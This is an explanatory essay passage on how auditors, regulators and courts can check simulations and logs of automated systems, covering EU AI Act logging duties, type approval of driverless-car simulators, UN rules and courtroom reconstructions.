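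An operator can also *register a forecast* with an outsider before a release, which prevents the operator from changing the pass mark afterwards. OpenAI's registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 let readers see how much the results changed after later corrections. Registration doesn't stop an operator from making many forecasts and publicising only the lucky ones. If an operator makes 20 independent, worthless forecasts and each has a 5% chance of looking right, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The auditor therefore needs a full list of the forecasts. The operator usually measures the outcome as well, so a fault in its measurements could make a bad forecast look good.

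To test a twin on *held-out episodes*, the auditor waits until the operator has frozen the twin's version, then picks recorded episodes that its developers haven't used. The twin receives the start of each episode and has to reproduce the rest. This exposes a twin that works only on familiar cases. If it reproduces all of 59 randomly chosen episodes, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than 5% of similar ones. The auditor should draw the episodes from a sealed log, because the operator could otherwise leave out those the twin handles badly. A pass is no evidence that the twin correctly predicts the results of actions the system didn't take.

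In a *rerun*, the auditor changes the assumptions and the operator's software does the calculation. The operator can offer this at its own offices or through a web page, without handing over the code. Reruns show when a result depends on one favourable assumption. In the example of the stationary truck, lowering the assumed braking from 8 to 7 metres per second squared turns a safe stop into a collision. But the auditor can change only the settings that the software offers, and so can't test how the driver behind would react if the twin doesn't model that.

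The auditor also needs to know about runs the operator didn't report. Suppose a car avoids a crash in only 30% of simulated runs. An operator who runs the scenario ten times has a 97% chance of getting at least one success, and could present that run, unaltered, as evidence. *Disclosure of failed runs* prevents this. If the simulator numbers every run automatically and the operator seals the list, a missing run leaves a visible gap. The list would still omit runs on an unregistered copy of the simulator.

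### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires some of this record-keeping. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider of the system and the organisation that uses it must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system after sale.

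The EU postponed the logging and retention duties in July 2026, through the amending regulation that Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets into the text of the Act. According to the regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, they were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from two later dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring;
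- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts.

A system already on the market by its date can stay on sale without meeting the new duties, unless its design changes significantly.

The postponement doesn't cover the Act's monitoring duty. But that duty applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are postponed, so it seems to have little practical effect before the later dates. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that providers will still need a monitoring plan. The Commission no longer has to impose a binding template and will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

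Even when the duties apply, they may not give an auditor enough for a replay. Article 12 sets out the purposes of the logs, such as identifying risks, but for most systems it doesn't list what they must contain. A provider could probably comply without keeping the full prompts and tool replies that a faithful replay requires. Keeping logs for six months can also be too short. For example, the NTSB was still investigating the Santa Monica collision eight months after it happened. An ordinary purchasing agent like the one that handled PR-2048 probably isn't high-risk, so the Act wouldn't require its operator to keep these logs.

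The logging duties don't apply directly to driverless cars either. The EU regulates these cars mainly through its vehicle approval rules, and only a few of the Act's articles apply in that area.

### How regulators judge a manufacturer's simulator

A manufacturer needs *type approval* before it can sell a type of vehicle in the EU. The 2022 regulation covers driverless vehicles that operate in set areas, on fixed routes or in car parks. Their approval can rest partly, but not solely, on simulation. The approval authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of tests on tracks and roads, and it chooses the combinations of speed, target and road layout.

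For the simulated part, the manufacturer must show that its tools are credible. It writes a "simulation handbook" that explains its assumptions, the limits of its models and the data behind them. It must identify which settings affect the results most, estimate the remaining uncertainty and add safety margins where necessary. It must also justify how far the simulation may differ from reality.

Some of these requirements would make an auditor's reruns easier. The manufacturer must store every version of the simulator that produced data for certification and be able to trace each result to the settings behind it. A simulator with random elements must also be able to repeat a run exactly. An official who doubts a result can therefore ask to see the same run again. But the storage rule doesn't cover a version whose results the manufacturer never submitted, so it could miss unfavourable runs.

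The manufacturer also picks the scenarios for validating the simulator and sets the accuracy it must reach. The authority must assess the manufacturer's documents, but physical tests of the complete simulator are optional. Officials may therefore approve a vehicle without independently measuring its simulator's accuracy.

After approval, the manufacturer must report serious collisions without delay and show every year that the vehicles' safety on the road is consistent with what the authority assessed before they went on sale. This is similar to checking a registered forecast, because the authority already has the earlier assessment. The manufacturer compiles the figures, usually as totals per hour or kilometre, but officials can ask for the supporting data.

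*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026, mainly to add requirements for automated valet parking. It didn't change the provisions on simulation or data recording.

The United Nations adopted similar rules for wider use in June, including a requirement that virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). There are two texts, a *UN Regulation* and a *Global Technical Regulation*, because countries approve vehicles in different ways. An approval authority reviews the manufacturer's evidence under the first, and a designated assessor reviews it under the second (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The second text has no direct effect on manufacturers until a country puts it into its own law (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving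 systems*).

The UN Regulation isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the participating countries at the end of July. It will count as adopted after six months, in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. A UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects it to take effect in January.

According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both texts rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring and *safety case*. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that a safety case uses argument and evidence to show that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Bluebird's assurance case also combines argument and evidence. Relying on a safety case suits automated vehicles because they meet far more situations than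 any fixed list of tests could cover. But outsiders can challenge a safety case only if they can see the evidence, whereas they can repeat a fixed test.

Assessors can also run their own tests to confirm the safety case. A European Commission proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would allow them to do this virtually, within the limits of what the simulator can represent. An assessor who chooses the scenario but uses the manufacturer's simulator can find a weakness that the manufacturer overlooked, but only if the simulator can reproduce it.

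### What a driverless car has to record

The EU's 2022 regulation requires driverless vehicles to record 17 kinds of event, including collisions, system failures, requests to a remote operator and the start of an emergency manoeuvre. Each entry must include the date, time, position and software version. The manufacturer has to protect the data from manipulation, and investigators must be able to retrieve it after a crash. The regulation recommends enough storage for 2,500 time-stamped entries, or about six months of use.

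These records are too coarse for many replays. The recorder gives the time in whole seconds and may be wrong by one second in either direction. In the example of the stationary truck, an error of 0.125 seconds was enough to reverse the finding. At 17 mph, a car travels 7.6 metres in a second, which is more than the distance to the child in the illustration of the Santa Monica collision.

The required events also don't include the moment when the software first detects a pedestrian. An auditor can tell from the record that the car began an emergency manoeuvre and which software it was running, but would usually need the operator's detailed logs to judge whether the car reacted soon enough.

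Privacy rules limit the record further. When investigators retrieve these events together with the data from the vehicle's crash recorder, the output must leave out the date and clock time, and shows only the time between each event and the crash trigger. This helps protect the owner's identity but makes the data harder to match with a traffic-light log or a shop's security camera footage.

The UN rules may provide more. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group on recorders agreed to a proposal that would require images from seven seconds before a triggering event until seven seconds after it. A car going 17 mph covers about 53 metres in seven seconds, so such images might have shown much of the Santa Monica street before the girl appeared. Missy Cummings wanted Waymo to release this kind of footage. But requiring a car to record images doesn't by itself give outsiders the right to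 see them.

### Simulations as evidence in court

Judges and jurors usually know less about simulators than regulators do, and a realistic video may persuade them more than it should. *Anticipating the risks and benefits of counterfactual world simulation models* (Kirfel, MacCoun and colleagues, 2023) discusses AI that could reconstruct an accident in 3D from security footage, sound recordings and witness statements, then show how events might have gone differently. No single system could do all of this at the time. The paper offers arguments and proposals but doesn't test them on jurors.

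Its main concern about presentation is a "seeing-is-believing" effect. A witness can say that a car was going "about 40", but a video has to show it at an exact speed. The video also has to fill in details that nobody recorded, such as where a pedestrian was looking. Viewers may not realise which parts come from evidence and which from the software.

The software may fill these gaps with stereotypes. Kirfel and colleagues give the example of a teenager who crosses the road while looking at a phone. The reconstruction should show the phone, because it was there. But when someone asks what would have happened if the teenager had behaved differently, the software may apply the stereotype that young people are careless and show the teenager being reckless in some other way. The researchers therefore recommend accurate physics but featureless figures for people, especially in the simulated alternatives.

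They also suggest showing several simulations ranked by likelihood, each labeled with its uncertainty. This works when evidence supports the ranking, as when skid marks make some speeds more likely than others. Ranking is harder for questions about a single case, such as the late order in the two-supplier example, where the data couldn't show which answer was more likely.

Courts have already dealt with simpler uses of AI. In *Washington v. Puloka* (2024), a trial judge in King County, Washington, excluded a phone video that the defence had enhanced with AI, because forensic video experts didn't generally accept the method. In 2025, a committee of the US federal courts published a draft rule, Rule 707, under which machine-generated evidence presented without an expert would have to meet the same standard of reliability as expert testimony.

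Lawyers can also mislead a court by choosing which alternatives to simulate. If a car hits a pedestrian, the driver's lawyers could show one simulation after another in which the pedestrian does something different and nobody gets hurt. Each might be accurate, but together they would make the pedestrian look responsible. Kirfel and colleagues would limit the alternatives to behaviour that was reasonable for that person in that place. Nobody should expect a pedestrian to predict a speeding car's exact path, for example.

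Even a simple question like "what if the driver hadn't been speeding?" doesn't specify how much slower the car should go, or from what point. Kirfel and colleagues suggest the smallest change that fits the question, which means slowing the car to the limit from where the limit begins. This rule works well for a speeding driver, but it doesn't help when the driver was within the limit and critics say a careful person would have gone slower still. For such cases, Kirfel and colleagues suggest simulating normal behaviour or a range of speeds.

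Kirfel and colleagues propose that when the two sides present rival simulations, both should have equal access to the models, before the trial and in court. Each side could then run its opponent's simulation with its own assumptions. This matters most when one side is a company and the other is an injured person who can't afford to build a simulator.

The earlier calculation for a child who comes into view 7.4 metres ahead shows how this could work. Suppose the company's simulation has an attentive human driver approach at 17 mph and hit the child at 14 mph. In the family's simulation, the driver responds equally fast but approaches at 10 mph and stops in time. When the family's expert enters 17 mph, that simulation also predicts an impact at 14 mph. The two sides therefore agree about the physics, and the court has to decide whether a careful driver would have slowed to 10 mph outside a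 school, which neither simulator can settle.

If the simulations still disagree after both sides enter the same assumptions, the court can test them against evidence that neither side used to build its model. Kirfel and colleagues suggest reconstructing an accident from all but one of the available recordings and checking the result against the one left out. Suppose a shop's camera shows the car passing a lamp post 1.2 seconds before the impact. A reconstruction that matches this timing is more credible than one that puts the car there 1.6 seconds before. If both reconstructions match the footage but give different answers about what would have happened if the driver had braked earlier, the experts should give the court both answers and identify the assumption that causes the difference.
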